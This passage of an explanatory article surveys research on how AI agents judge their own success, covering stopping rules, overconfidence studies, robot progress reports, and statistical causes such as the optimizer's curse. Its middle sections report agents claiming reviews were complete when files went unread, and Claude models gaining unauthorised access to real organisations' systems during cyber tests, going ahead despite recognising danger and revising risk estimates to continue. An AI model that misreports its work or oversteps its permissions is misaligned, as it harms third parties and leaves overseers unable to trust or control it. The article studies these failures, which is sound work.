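All of these rules return an answer when they stop. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) adds the option to give up without answering. The model answers when its confidence reaches an upper threshold and gives up when its confidence falls below a lower one. The lower threshold rises as the chain gets longer, so the model can continue only if its confidence keeps increasing.

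This creates two risks: the model may answer wrongly because it is overconfident, or give up on a question it would have solved. Wang and colleagues measure the second risk with a loss equal to the share of answers, from the point where the model gives up, that would have been right. If three of the next four answers, counting the current one, would have been right, the loss is 0.75.

They set the thresholds with a safety margin that depends on the number of test questions, $n$:

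$$\text{observed risk} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} \;\le\; \text{risk limit}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. In tests with Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, 50 questions were enough to keep the risk on new questions below the limit. Without the margin, the risk was often too high. But if $\delta$ is 5%, the margin with 50 questions is 17 percentage points, so a rule can meet a 20% limit only if it makes at most one error in the 50. Certifying a 5% limit takes at least 600 questions, compared with 59 for the exact test above. When Dong and colleagues used this looser kind of bound, their learned rule's average saving fell from 22.7% to 0.9%.

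Giving up early saved the most tokens when many questions were too hard for the model. With only an upper confidence threshold, the model rarely became confident enough to stop on those questions and kept reasoning until it ran out of tokens. An agent that gives up early can also take a fallback action or ask for help.

The lower threshold was less reliable when Wang and colleagues set it using short chains and applied it to long ones. It can also raise the error rate among the answers the model still gives. Suppose a model would get 90 of 100 questions right. If it gives up on 45 of those 90 and on one of the 10 it would get wrong, 9 of its 54 remaining answers are wrong, and its error rate rises from 10% to about 17%.

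Wang and colleagues also moved thresholds between mathematics and science questions, and the risk stayed below the limit. This seems to conflict with the 18 failures that Dong and colleagues found, but the wide safety margin may have kept the risk below the limit despite the change.

### One dangerous question

Like KnowNo's guarantee, these are averages, so they don't limit the risk on any particular question. Suppose that 100 of a service's 10,000 questions concern drug doses, where a wrong answer could kill someone. A stopping rule could lose the correct answers to all 100 and to 300 harmless questions, and its lost-correct risk would be 4%, within the 5% limit. A test set of 500 questions would contain only about five on drug doses, too few to reveal the problem.

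The lost-correct risk also excludes questions that full reasoning gets wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-8B got about 38% wrong when it reasoned to the end. A rule that met the 5% limit could therefore get about 43% wrong. Dong and colleagues trained their learned rule to treat stopping as safe when full reasoning would be wrong anyway. That makes sense for saving tokens, but a doctor would want the model to indicate that it has no reliable answer in those cases.

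An operator who can recognise dangerous questions could test the stopping rule on those alone. Certifying that the rule loses at most one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 labelled dangerous questions with no losses, and certifying one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The operator could instead turn off early stopping for dangerous questions. The rule would then lose none of them, but the model would still make the errors it makes with full reasoning.

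## How well AI agents judge their own success

A stopping rule ends the work on a single question, but an AI agent that repairs software or tidies a room may take dozens of steps, and a late mistake can undo the earlier ones. Its operator has to decide whether to trust the result, check it or take over. An obvious guide is the agent's own estimate of whether it succeeded.

An agent can fail its operator in three ways: it may not know that something is wrong, it may know and not report it, or it may know and act anyway. For example, an agent that deletes a folder somebody needs may have had no sign that anyone needed it, may have seen a warning and then reported that everything went well, or may have noted the warning in its reasoning and deleted the folder anyway. More accurate self-assessment fixes only the first kind of failure.

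It is hard to say what a language model knows. A workable test is whether its context (the text it can draw on) contains the evidence and whether the model interprets that evidence correctly when asked.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested three leading coding models in February 2026. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. Each model attempted the tasks, and separate copies of the same model estimated the chance of success. Some copies saw only the problem and the existing code. Others followed the attempt and gave estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Others reviewed the finished patch (the proposed code change), some with instructions to look for bugs first.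 The estimators could read files but not run the tests.

The table gives the average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter done | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Half done | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
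| Three quarters done | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After, ordinary review | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

After finishing the work, all three models estimated their chance of success at more than twice the true rate. Their estimates barely separated good patches from bad ones, with AUROCs close to the 0.5 expected by chance. An operator who accepted every patch that the ordinary reviewer gave at least a 70% chance of success would accept 72% of the failed patches.

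GPT's confidence fell during the work in 71% of tasks, and Claude's fell in 97%. The drop was about as large in attempts that went on to succeed as in those that failed. Claude's confidence fell a little further in successful attempts (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). An operator who halted attempts when confidence fell would therefore have stopped some that were going to succeed.

The estimates made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than the ordinary reviewers' estimates did. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, the difference could be chance, but it went the same way for all three models. On a task involving a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the estimator gave a 45% chance of success before the work and pointed out that the agent might not know the exact name of a setting. The reviewer saw a plausible patch and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

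This design detects a model's ignorance of its own success as long as its stated estimates match its internal ones. A model that internally rated its patch as doubtful but habitually reported high numbers would get the same scores as one that could not tell whether its patch worked. Kaddour and colleagues suspect something like this in Gemini, whose near-constant estimates of 99% may reflect a tendency to avoid expressing uncertainty.

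### What looking for bugs improves

Asking the models to look for bugs lowered every model's estimates. At the same 70% threshold, the share of failed patches that would be accepted fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line fix for a library website that turned out to fail. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another function would still leave the new field out of the output, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

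A reviewer told to look for bugs may lower its estimates because it finds real faults or because the instructions make its estimates more pessimistic for every patch. Kaddour and colleagues tested this by comparing the drop on good patches with the drop on bad ones. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so the instructions had only made them more pessimistic. Claude's fell by 8 points on good patches and 16 on bad ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. Claude and Gemini may therefore have found real faults, but the samples are too small to be sure.

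If an estimator is simply too optimistic, the operator can correct its numbers without running it again. Platt scaling, a standard method, uses known outcomes to fit a curve that converts each stated confidence into a success rate. It cut the calibration error of GPT's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01. Having GPT look for bugs lowered the error only to 0.30 and more than doubled the price of a review.

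Despite the 0.01, the corrected estimates give the operator little idea which patches work. A rising curve can't change the order of the estimates, so the AUROC stays at 0.58, and with ranking that weak, most of the corrected estimates must lie fairly close to 35%. The operator learns little beyond the overall success rate of about a third, as with the agent in the first section that gave 70% to every answer.

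A newer method breaks the question up. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, have a language model split "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims, collect the evidence for each from the record of the work, and rate each claim separately. The overall confidence is the product of the ratings:

$$c = c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n$$

If the claim that a bug is gone gets a probability of 0.9 and the claim that the repair broke nothing else gets 0.8, multiplying them gives an estimate of 0.72. The model also marks claims that the agent never verified, for instance because it gave up on running the tests. On all three sets of tasks, with about 2,100 attempts by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3, this method gave better calibration than asking for a single number. Its best version cost 4 to 7 cents per estimate.

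The product is correct only if the claims are independent given the evidence. If every repair that fails to remove the bug also breaks something else, the true chance of success is 0.8, not 0.72. Multiplying also lowers the estimate with every added claim, which reduces overconfidence even when it adds no insight. King and colleagues warn against trusting calibration alone, because one rival method they tested seemed well calibrated but ranked attempts almost at random.

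### Robots in simulated homes

A household robot can often see whether it succeeded, for example by checking that the cup is on the table, whereas a coding agent may never see the tests that decide whether it did. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from late 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 tasks each in simulated homes. The tasks ranged from waving a hand to cleaning a stain and then sitting down.

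In about half of the runs, the simulator introduced a failure, such as making the robot drop what it was holding or stop short of its destination. The model got no error message, but the next camera image and list of visible objects usually revealed the problem. At every step, the model reported which requirements were met and whether its last action had brought progress, no change or a setback. It also predicted which requirements would be met at the end. It gave a confidence for each answer, and the simulator's records showed whether the answer was right.

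All eight models overestimated their progress, and the error grew during a run. In the last third, their estimates of completion were 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points too high. They often counted an action as progress when nothing relevant had changed, such as eating an aubergine when the task was to eat bread.

The models also missed setbacks. When one robot dropped its bread, the model inferred from the empty hand that the robot had eaten it, and reported progress with 88% confidence. The bread was visible on the floor, and the robot was as hungry as before. Another model correctly reported progress when it picked up a mop, then reported no change when the mop fell. Its confidence was 99% both times.

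False reports of progress also made models more confident that they would finish the task. When a model changed its forecast at the same time as a false progress report, its predicted completion rose by 31 points on average and its forecast accuracy fell by 27 points.

Even so, the forecasts improved over a run, starting close to complete success and falling towards the true result. After the work, every model judged the outcome more accurately than it had predicted it, though still too favourably. Most changes to a forecast made it more accurate, but the models rarely made them. They kept the same forecast from one step to the next 87.5% of the time, and nine tenths of those unchanged forecasts predicted complete success.

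The models' confidence was too high but still useful. For reports of current progress, the AUROC ran from 0.63 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.93 for GPT-6.1 Terra. A model can score well by being less confident about hard tasks than easy ones, which could explain part of these results. But when Yang and colleagues compared only reports from the same run, Terra still scored 0.95 and Gemini 0.56. An operator could therefore expect to find many of Terra's mistakes by checking its least confident reports first, but this would hardly work with Gemini.

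On tasks held back from the fitting, recalibration reduced the calibration error for every model and every kind of report. For the judgments DeepSeek made after the work, the error fell from 0.35 to 0.14. The lowest error was 0.0003, for Gemini's reports of what the last action had changed. Gemini's corrected confidences in these reports were nearly the same, which made them almost perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors.

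Like the coding study, this test mainly detects ignorance, which here was often avoidable because the evidence was in the image and the object list. The test can't rule out that a model noticed a setback and didn't mention it, though the tasks gave it no obvious reason to leave it out.

### When more evidence helps

The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether an agent judges its success better as it sees more of its work. In the simulated homes, all eight models had lower calibration error when they judged the outcome after the work than before it. For the coding agents, reviewing the finished patch did not consistently improve either calibration or ranking.

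The kind of evidence probably explains much of this. The robot could look at the room, while the coding reviewer had the patch but no test results. Nearly all the reviewer's new evidence was therefore the agent's own work, which looked plausible whether or not it was right. More evidence from the world also isn't enough by itself. The robots judged their current progress less accurately late in a run, when they had to check both what the last action had done and whether earlier achievements still held.

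The improvement in the homes is also smaller on some measures. The AUROC of judgments about the outcome was higher after the work than before it for five of the eight models and lower for the other three.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) had already found mixed results with older models. Ten models, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on 499 software tasks and estimated their chance of success after each tool call. Only four, all from OpenAI, ranked tasks by their chance of success significantly better at the end than at the start. Models that reasoned at length before answering were no better at this than the others.

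The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 became much less confident in the coding study by Kaddour and colleagues. The studies used different models and tasks, and they also measured confidence differently. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate copy examine the attempt and consider signs of confusion, among other things. A change in average confidence may therefore reflect how the researchers asked more than how the work was going.

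*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that early uncertainty did not reliably predict failure for agents that search the web to answer research questions, in any of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. These agents often switch approaches, so low confidence halfway through may concern an approach the agent is about to drop. Training can improve early estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) cut a small model's calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12, though the model learned to predict which tasks it would fail more than which individual attempts would fail.

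### Whether agents act on their estimates

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models make sensible decisions given what they believe. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, which it could accept or decline. Success earned \$1 and failure lost \$1. They chose the contracts so that the model could complete half of them. Because the gain and loss are equal, the model should accept whenever it thinks success is more likely than failure. If it puts its chance at 70% on every contract, it should accept them all, expecting to earn 40 cents from each, but it will break even on average because it can complete only half.

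This is roughly what happened to GPT-4.1, which kept accepting too many contracts even after it had seen itself fail, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 also remained overconfident, but it became cautious enough to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose even though it had hardly improved at predicting which contracts it could complete.

All the models made approximately rational decisions given their own estimates and attitudes to risk. Their losses therefore came from not knowing whether they would succeed, and there was little sign that they went ahead when they knew they would fail. Of these experiments on self-estimates, only this one can separate the two explanations, because it records both a belief and a costly choice. This assumes that the stated estimates guided the models' choices, which is plausible because they predicted those choices well.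 But the worst outcome was losing a dollar, and the models had to decide without reasoning first.

### Reports that leave out unfinished work

To detect an agent that knows something but doesn't report it, a study needs to test a fact that the agent could easily have got right. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents correctly reported which files they had opened. They asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review collections of files and report how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted into each model's context, and a file counted as read if the model had read even one line of it.

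The agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. They claimed the review was complete in 52.8% of those runs and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader in one of these ways ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and more capable models within a family did not disclose gaps more often.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Reviews falsely presented as complete missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for reviews in which every file was opened. Reviews with a disclosed gap warned readers that they were incomplete, although they missed more defects, at 77%.

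An agent's record of its own actions was in its context, so this is the best evidence here of failure to report. It still doesn't prove that the agent knew. A model may write "I reviewed all the files" without using the record, because such reports usually end that way. Smyth and colleagues deliberately draw no conclusion about intent. In either case, the operator's remedy is to compare the report with the log.

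That comparison catches false claims about the agent's actions but can miss false claims about their results. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done". It had sent the changes to the wrong branch of the project, so the people waiting for them did not receive them. The agent had done what it reported, and may not have detected that the delivery had failed.

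### Agents that discounted the evidence

Some of the most serious cases happened outside planned experiments on self-assessment. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it.

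Anthropic's explanation in July was that the models seemed to believe their targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew this explanation as too strong because it relied on what the models had written about their beliefs. The fuller investigation found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it pursues its task even when this could do harm.

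In the worst case, involving Claude Mythos 5, investigators showed each piece of evidence the model had received to a fresh copy of it, without the surrounding history. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement that the systems were real. The model could recognise the evidence but rarely did so while it was pursuing the task.

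The researchers then reran the model from just before it committed to a harmful plan, adding stronger signs that its surroundings were real. The share of reruns in which its output stated that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies of a model acting despite identifying a danger. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and in 22% of those reruns the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out instead.

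Even a small chance that a target is real can be enough reason for a model to stop. By the earlier rule, it should act only if the chance of harm is below $G/(G+H)$. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. At that figure, it should stop if the harm would exceed 19 times the gain, and an attack on a stranger's system is surely far worse than failing a test exercise. When the questioner asked why it was continuing, the model lowered its estimate to 1% or 2%. A threshold gives little protection if the model can revise its estimate to suit the plan.

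Weaker evidence suggests that the model also held back what it knew. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that the answer was private, and in 13% otherwise. Tools for reading its internal activity found possible signs of doubts that it had not written down, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, without checking whether it was allowed to attack it. It said it had permission 75% of the time when asked, but always conceded that nobody had given permission when asked who had. When investigators added a notice forbidding access, it took far fewer actions against the company, and a direct instruction stopped it completely.

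In two further cases, models could tell that they were stuck but had no acceptable way to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 correctly recognised that it could no longer complete its task and tried to end it. The command didn't work, so it tried seven more times during the run and otherwise carried on. Another model turned to real systems after losing access to its assigned target. In reruns where it could abandon the task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering the loss.

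Anthropic also tested newer models in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the test can't show how often they would mistake a real system for a simulation.

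## Why self-assessment errs

Most of the AI agents in those studies overestimated their own success. Training may explain part of this, but some causes of error would affect any agent with limited resources, even one whose individual estimates are unbiased.

### The option that looks best

An estimate is unbiased if its errors average zero. Suppose an agent makes an unbiased estimate of each option's value and chooses the option with the highest estimate. An option is more likely to have the highest estimate if its error is positive, so the chosen option's estimate is too high on average. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

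Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $a$ be the option the agent takes and $b$ the option that is really best. The estimate for $a$ is at least as high as the estimate for $b$, and the true value of $a$ is no higher than that of $b$, so

$$\hat U(a) - U(a) \;\ge\; \hat U(b) - U(b)$$

The right side averages zero because $b$ is the best option whatever its estimate is. The left side, the winner's overestimate, therefore can't average less than zero.

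The effect is largest when all the options are equally good. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, all $n$ errors are below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)^n$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability for a single one. The winner's average overestimate is then

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of a single error:

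| Number of options | 1 | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate | 0 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The overestimate shrinks when the options differ more in value. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting an error in their original simulations, considered three options worth −1, 0 and 1. The agent picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54 on average. If the options are worth −3, 0 and 3, it picks the best one 98% of the time and the average overestimate is 0.07.

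The choice may still be the best one available, as the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses. But an inflated estimate does harm when the agent compares its chosen plan with something whose value it knows, such as a fallback action. Suppose the fallback is worth exactly 1 and every other plan is worth 0, with the same noise as before. An agent that considers one plan will wrongly prefer it to the fallback 16% of the time, and considering ten plans raises the error rate to 82%. Simon's persistent agent, which keeps its standard and widens its search, has the same weakness, because the more options it examines, the more likely a bad one will seem to meet the standard.

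### Correcting for selection

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with what the agent knew beforehand. Suppose the true values of options follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the errors have variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a true value $u$, given the estimate $\hat U$, is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(u-m)^2}{2\tau^2} - \frac{(\hat U-u)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

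This is another normal distribution, so its mean is at its peak. At the peak, $(u-m)/\tau^2 = (\hat U-u)/\sigma^2$, which gives the corrected estimate

$$u = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat U - m)$$

The agent moves every estimate towards $m$, and noisier estimates further. With $m = 0$ and $\tau = \sigma = 1$, it halves them all. Among 100 such options, the highest raw estimate averages 3.55 and the true value of that option averages 1.77, which matches the average corrected estimate. Selection causes no further bias, because the corrected estimate is the average true value given the estimates, and the agent's choice depends only on the estimates.

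If all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction leaves their order unchanged and affects only the comparison with a fallback. Unequal noise can change which plan ranks highest. In the same example, a plan with an estimate of 6 and an error with standard deviation 3 has a corrected value of 0.6. A plan with an estimate of 1.5 and an error with standard deviation 0.5 has a corrected value of 1.2, so the agent should prefer the second plan.

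Ben-Haim notes that the weak point is where the agent gets these distributions. If the agent assumes $\tau = 1$ but the true figure is 0.5, its corrected estimate for the best of 100 options is still 0.84 too high on average. The correction also fails if it leaves out the kind of error that matters. In the earlier example, if the planner believed that all its estimates were equally noisy, it would lower the weak bridge's estimate a little and still choose the bridge.

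An agent can avoid needing a prior by choosing an option with one set of data and estimating the chosen option's value with another, but this leaves less data for each step. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared several corrections for randomised experiments and found that none was best in every case. Splitting the data worked best when the options were similar, and the uncorrected estimate worked best when they were very different.

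### Overestimation in learned value functions

A learning agent can make the same mistake thousands of times and build each new estimate on the last. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in Q-learning, a method that estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each act $a$ in each state $s$. After the act brings reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the agent updates its estimate:

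$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The maximum selects whichever estimate is highest. If $n$ acts are equally good and their errors are spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the new estimate is too high on average by

$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With five acts, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the overestimate from one update is 0.066. The next update carries this error forward and adds its own. If that happens at every step, the total grows toward $0.066/(1-0.99)$, or 6.6. In one of Thrun and Schwartz's simulations, learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

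If every value were too high by the same amount, the agent would still choose correctly. But the overestimate grows with the number of similar acts. With $\varepsilon = 1$, and before discounting, it is 0.33 in a state with two equally good acts and about 0.90 in a state with twenty. The agent will therefore tend to favour states where it has many options it knows little about.

Small errors also matter because neighbouring states on a long path have nearly the same value. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that if reaching the goal is worth 1, an agent with five possible actions and a goal 60 steps away should be expected to fail when $\varepsilon$ is above 0.0094. Their simulated robot, which had to steer around an obstacle, failed completely to learn when $\gamma$ was 0.98.

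Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* proposes keeping two value functions, one to pick the best action and the other to estimate its value. If the first overrates an action by chance, that error doesn't inflate the second's estimate. The estimate can instead be too low, because the first function sometimes picks an action that isn't the best. An agent deciding whether to leave a safe fallback is usually better off underestimating the alternative than overestimating it.

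### When deeper search gives worse choices

In the early 1980s, Don Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl found artificial games in which programs chose worse moves when they looked further ahead. Researchers call this *lookahead pathology*. The programs used minimax search, which scores the positions a few moves ahead and works backwards, assuming each player picks the move with the best score for them.

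A small version of their model shows how it happens. Every position has two moves, the player to move wins 61.8% of positions at every level, and the values of different positions on the same level are independent. (The figure is 61.8% because a player loses only if both moves lead to positions the opponent wins, and $1 - 0.618^2 = 0.618$.) The program's scoring function misjudges 10% of positions, however deep they are:

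| Levels of lookahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions misjudged | 10.0% | 11.7% | 14.1% | 16.0% |

To recognise a lost position, the program must correctly evaluate both positions that can follow it, which it does only 81% of the time. A deeper search uses more scores, and minimax treats every score as exact.

Ordinary chess mostly avoids this problem because nearby positions tend to have the same winner. A player who is a queen ahead is still winning after most sensible moves. In the small model, when a position and all its continuations have the same winner, the scoring function's errors largely cancel out. Looking two levels ahead then cuts the error rate from 10% to 3.6% if the player to move is winning, and to 2.0% if that player is losing.

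Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (*When is it better not to look ahead?*, 2010) found that lookahead pathology is worst when each position has many moves, nearby positions have little in common, and the scoring function gives only a few different scores. They found it in some parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) reports that it is a practical problem in real-time path-finding, where an agent plans a few steps at a time.

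Monte Carlo tree search can also make worse decisions when it searches more. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested UCT, a widely used version of the method, on artificial games in which they could set how often a wrong move turns a win into a loss. They proved that if every wrong move does so, and UCT spreads its search evenly enough, more search leads to worse decisions even if UCT scores every position perfectly.

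The cause is that UCT averages the results it finds below each move. Take a game with two moves per position, one right and one wrong, whenever the player to move is winning. The share of positions that are wins for the program is then:

| Levels below the move | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the right move | 100% | 75% | 69% |
| After the wrong move | 50% | 62.5% | 66% |

As the search goes deeper, the two averages come together, and the program can no longer tell which move is right.

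In experiments with 500 games per setting, UCT got worse with more search in all the settings where every wrong move lost. When 90% of wrong moves lost, the effect occurred mainly in games with many moves per position and when UCT searched evenly. At 50%, the effect almost disappeared. Nguyen and Ramanujan also sampled chess positions, and in 40% to 50% of them, more than 90% of the alternative moves changed the winner. They didn't show that UCT gets worse at chess, where the mix of positions changes during a game.

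They recommend plotting decision quality against search effort before using such a program. Making the plot requires problems with known right answers. Without the plot, a monitor that assumes more computation improves the answer would let the program run past its best decision.

### Checkers that share the reasoner's mistakes

A second program can also check the first for errors. This helps less when the two make the same mistakes.

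Suppose a planner writes 1,000 plans and 100 of them are wrong. A checker catches 90% of mistakes and never rejects a good plan. If the mistakes it misses are random, 10 wrong plans get through, and a second check leaves one. Now suppose that 60 of the 100 mistakes come from an outdated map that the checker also uses. It misses all of those and still catches 90% of the rest:

| Checks passed | Wrong plans left, independent errors | Wrong plans left, shared map |
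|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 64 |
| 2 | 1 | 60.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 60.04 |

An agent that treats three checks as independent will estimate that about one approved plan in 9,000 is wrong. With the shared map, the true figure is one in 16. A weaker checker with its own map, which catches only 70% of each kind of mistake, would leave 30 of 100 wrong plans after one check. That is fewer than the better checker leaves, however many times it checks.

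The problem gets worse when an agent keeps writing plans until one passes the check. On a harder task, the planner might get 900 of 1,000 plans wrong, with the map causing the same share of the errors. The checker would then approve 576 wrong plans along with the 100 good ones, so the agent would end up with a wrong plan 85% of the time.

The operator should therefore test a checker on the reasoner's own mistakes. A checker that catches 90% of mistakes from other sources might catch only 36% of the reasoner's. Shared errors may also help explain why coding models reviewed their own patches so poorly, though the lack of test results is another possible reason.

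Errors shared between options do less damage. Smith and Winkler give the example of several ways to develop an oil field, all valued using the same estimate of how much oil it holds. If that estimate is too high, every option looks too good, but their ranking may not change. The error misleads the company mainly when it compares drilling with not drilling.

### Missing hypotheses

The outdated map is an example of a wider problem. An agent reasons within a simplified model of its situation, which Savage called a "small world", and its confidence is conditional on that model.

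For example, a robot might consider only two hypotheses about a district: that 1% of its roads are dangerous, or that 5% are. In fact 20% are. After the robot checks 100 roads and finds 20 dangerous, the evidence favours the 5% hypothesis by more than a trillion to one. The robot is now almost certain of a figure that is a quarter of the true one, even though it has applied Bayes' rule correctly.

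A larger set of hypotheses would help, but no agent can include every possibility. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that an agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot store a fully accurate model of it. Its hypotheses therefore leave out the truth, and many theoretical guarantees for Bayesian reasoning do not apply.

The agent can still detect that the true hypothesis is missing from its set by comparing its hypotheses with a simple predictor that assumes no particular theory. The robot could predict danger from the frequency so far, using $(s+1)/(n+2)$ after $s$ dangerous roads out of $n$. On the 100 roads, this predictor gives the observed sequence about 117,000 times the probability that the 5% hypothesis does. If either of the robot's hypotheses were true, the predictor would have at most a one in 117,000 chance of ever outperforming both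 by that factor, so the robot should conclude that both are wrong.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a test of this kind in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, which asks when it is worthwhile for an agent to consider a richer set of hypotheses. In their experiments, a learner sees numbers from 1 to 16, each labelled 0 or 1, and random noise flips 8% of the labels. Under each of the learner's current hypotheses, the label is 1 from some number upwards. The richer set adds rules under which the label is 1 only between two numbers.

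In one case, a rule starting at 4 fits everything except two labels for the number 15. The exact probability of a rule with both a lower and an upper limit is 71%, and the probability that 15 is just an exception is 21%. The learner knows the next question is about 16, where the two explanations disagree. Given the same evidence, its best choice depends on how many resources the richer set of rules requires. If it requires few, the learner should adopt it at once. If it requires a moderate amount, the learner should wait for the answer about 16, and if it requires many, it should record 15 as an exception and carry on.

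Let $p$ be the probability that the learner needs the richer set, $H$ the number of predictions left, and $c$ the price. If the learner loses $\Delta$ per prediction by wrongly keeping the old set and $\delta$ by wrongly expanding it, then expanding now is better than never expanding when

$$H\,[\,p\Delta - (1-p)\delta\,] > c$$

With $p = 0.71$, $\Delta = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, expanding is worth up to about 6 if 30 predictions remain, but only about 1 if 5 remain.

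Small models that Li and colleagues trained on this task came close to the best policy, but language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did not. At the points where expanding was best, the language models' predictions had moved towards the richer rule in 53% to 65% of cases, yet ten of the thirteen models never expanded. When the prompt stated the gain from expanding, most models responded to that gain but not to the price or the time left. Three models that could reason at length responded sensibly to all of these factors. When the gain had to be estimated from the observations alone, only one of those three models finished reasoning, and it failed to estimate the gain. Much larger models may do better.

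The task is also easier than the real problem in one respect, because the robot already has the richer set of hypotheses. The robot can learn from its test that both its hypotheses are wrong, but in most situations it would still have to think of the right one.

### Situations that look the same

Even a complete set of hypotheses is sometimes not enough to choose the right act. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) applies a classical result to programs that choose how to adjust a trained model after deployment. The result is that if two equally likely situations produce the same evidence but call for different acts, any rule based on that evidence will choose wrongly at least half the time.

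Suppose a robot's camera can't see dark cars at night, so a clear road and a road with a dark car give the same images. However the robot processes the images, it crosses with the same probability $q$ on either road. It is right with probability $q$ on the clear road and $1-q$ on the other, which averages one half. Its confidence also comes from the images, so however much it computes, it will be just as confident on the dangerous road as on the clear one.

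If the evidence differs a little, the chance of a wrong choice is at least

$$\frac{1 - \text{TV}}{2}$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two situations give to any set of observations. The road check in the earlier example raised an alarm on 75% of dangerous roads and 10% of safe ones, so TV is 0.65. If the two kinds of road are equally common, no rule that relies on the alarm alone can be wrong less than 17.5% of the time.

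The bound limits how often the agent can find the best act, but the agent can still choose which mistake to risk. In the dark-car example, a robot that always waits and one that always crosses are each wrong half the time. Waiting loses 6 on clear roads and nothing on dangerous ones, or 3 on average, while crossing loses 502 on average. But the robot can prefer waiting only if its hypotheses include an unseen car. Without that hypothesis, it will cross with full confidence.

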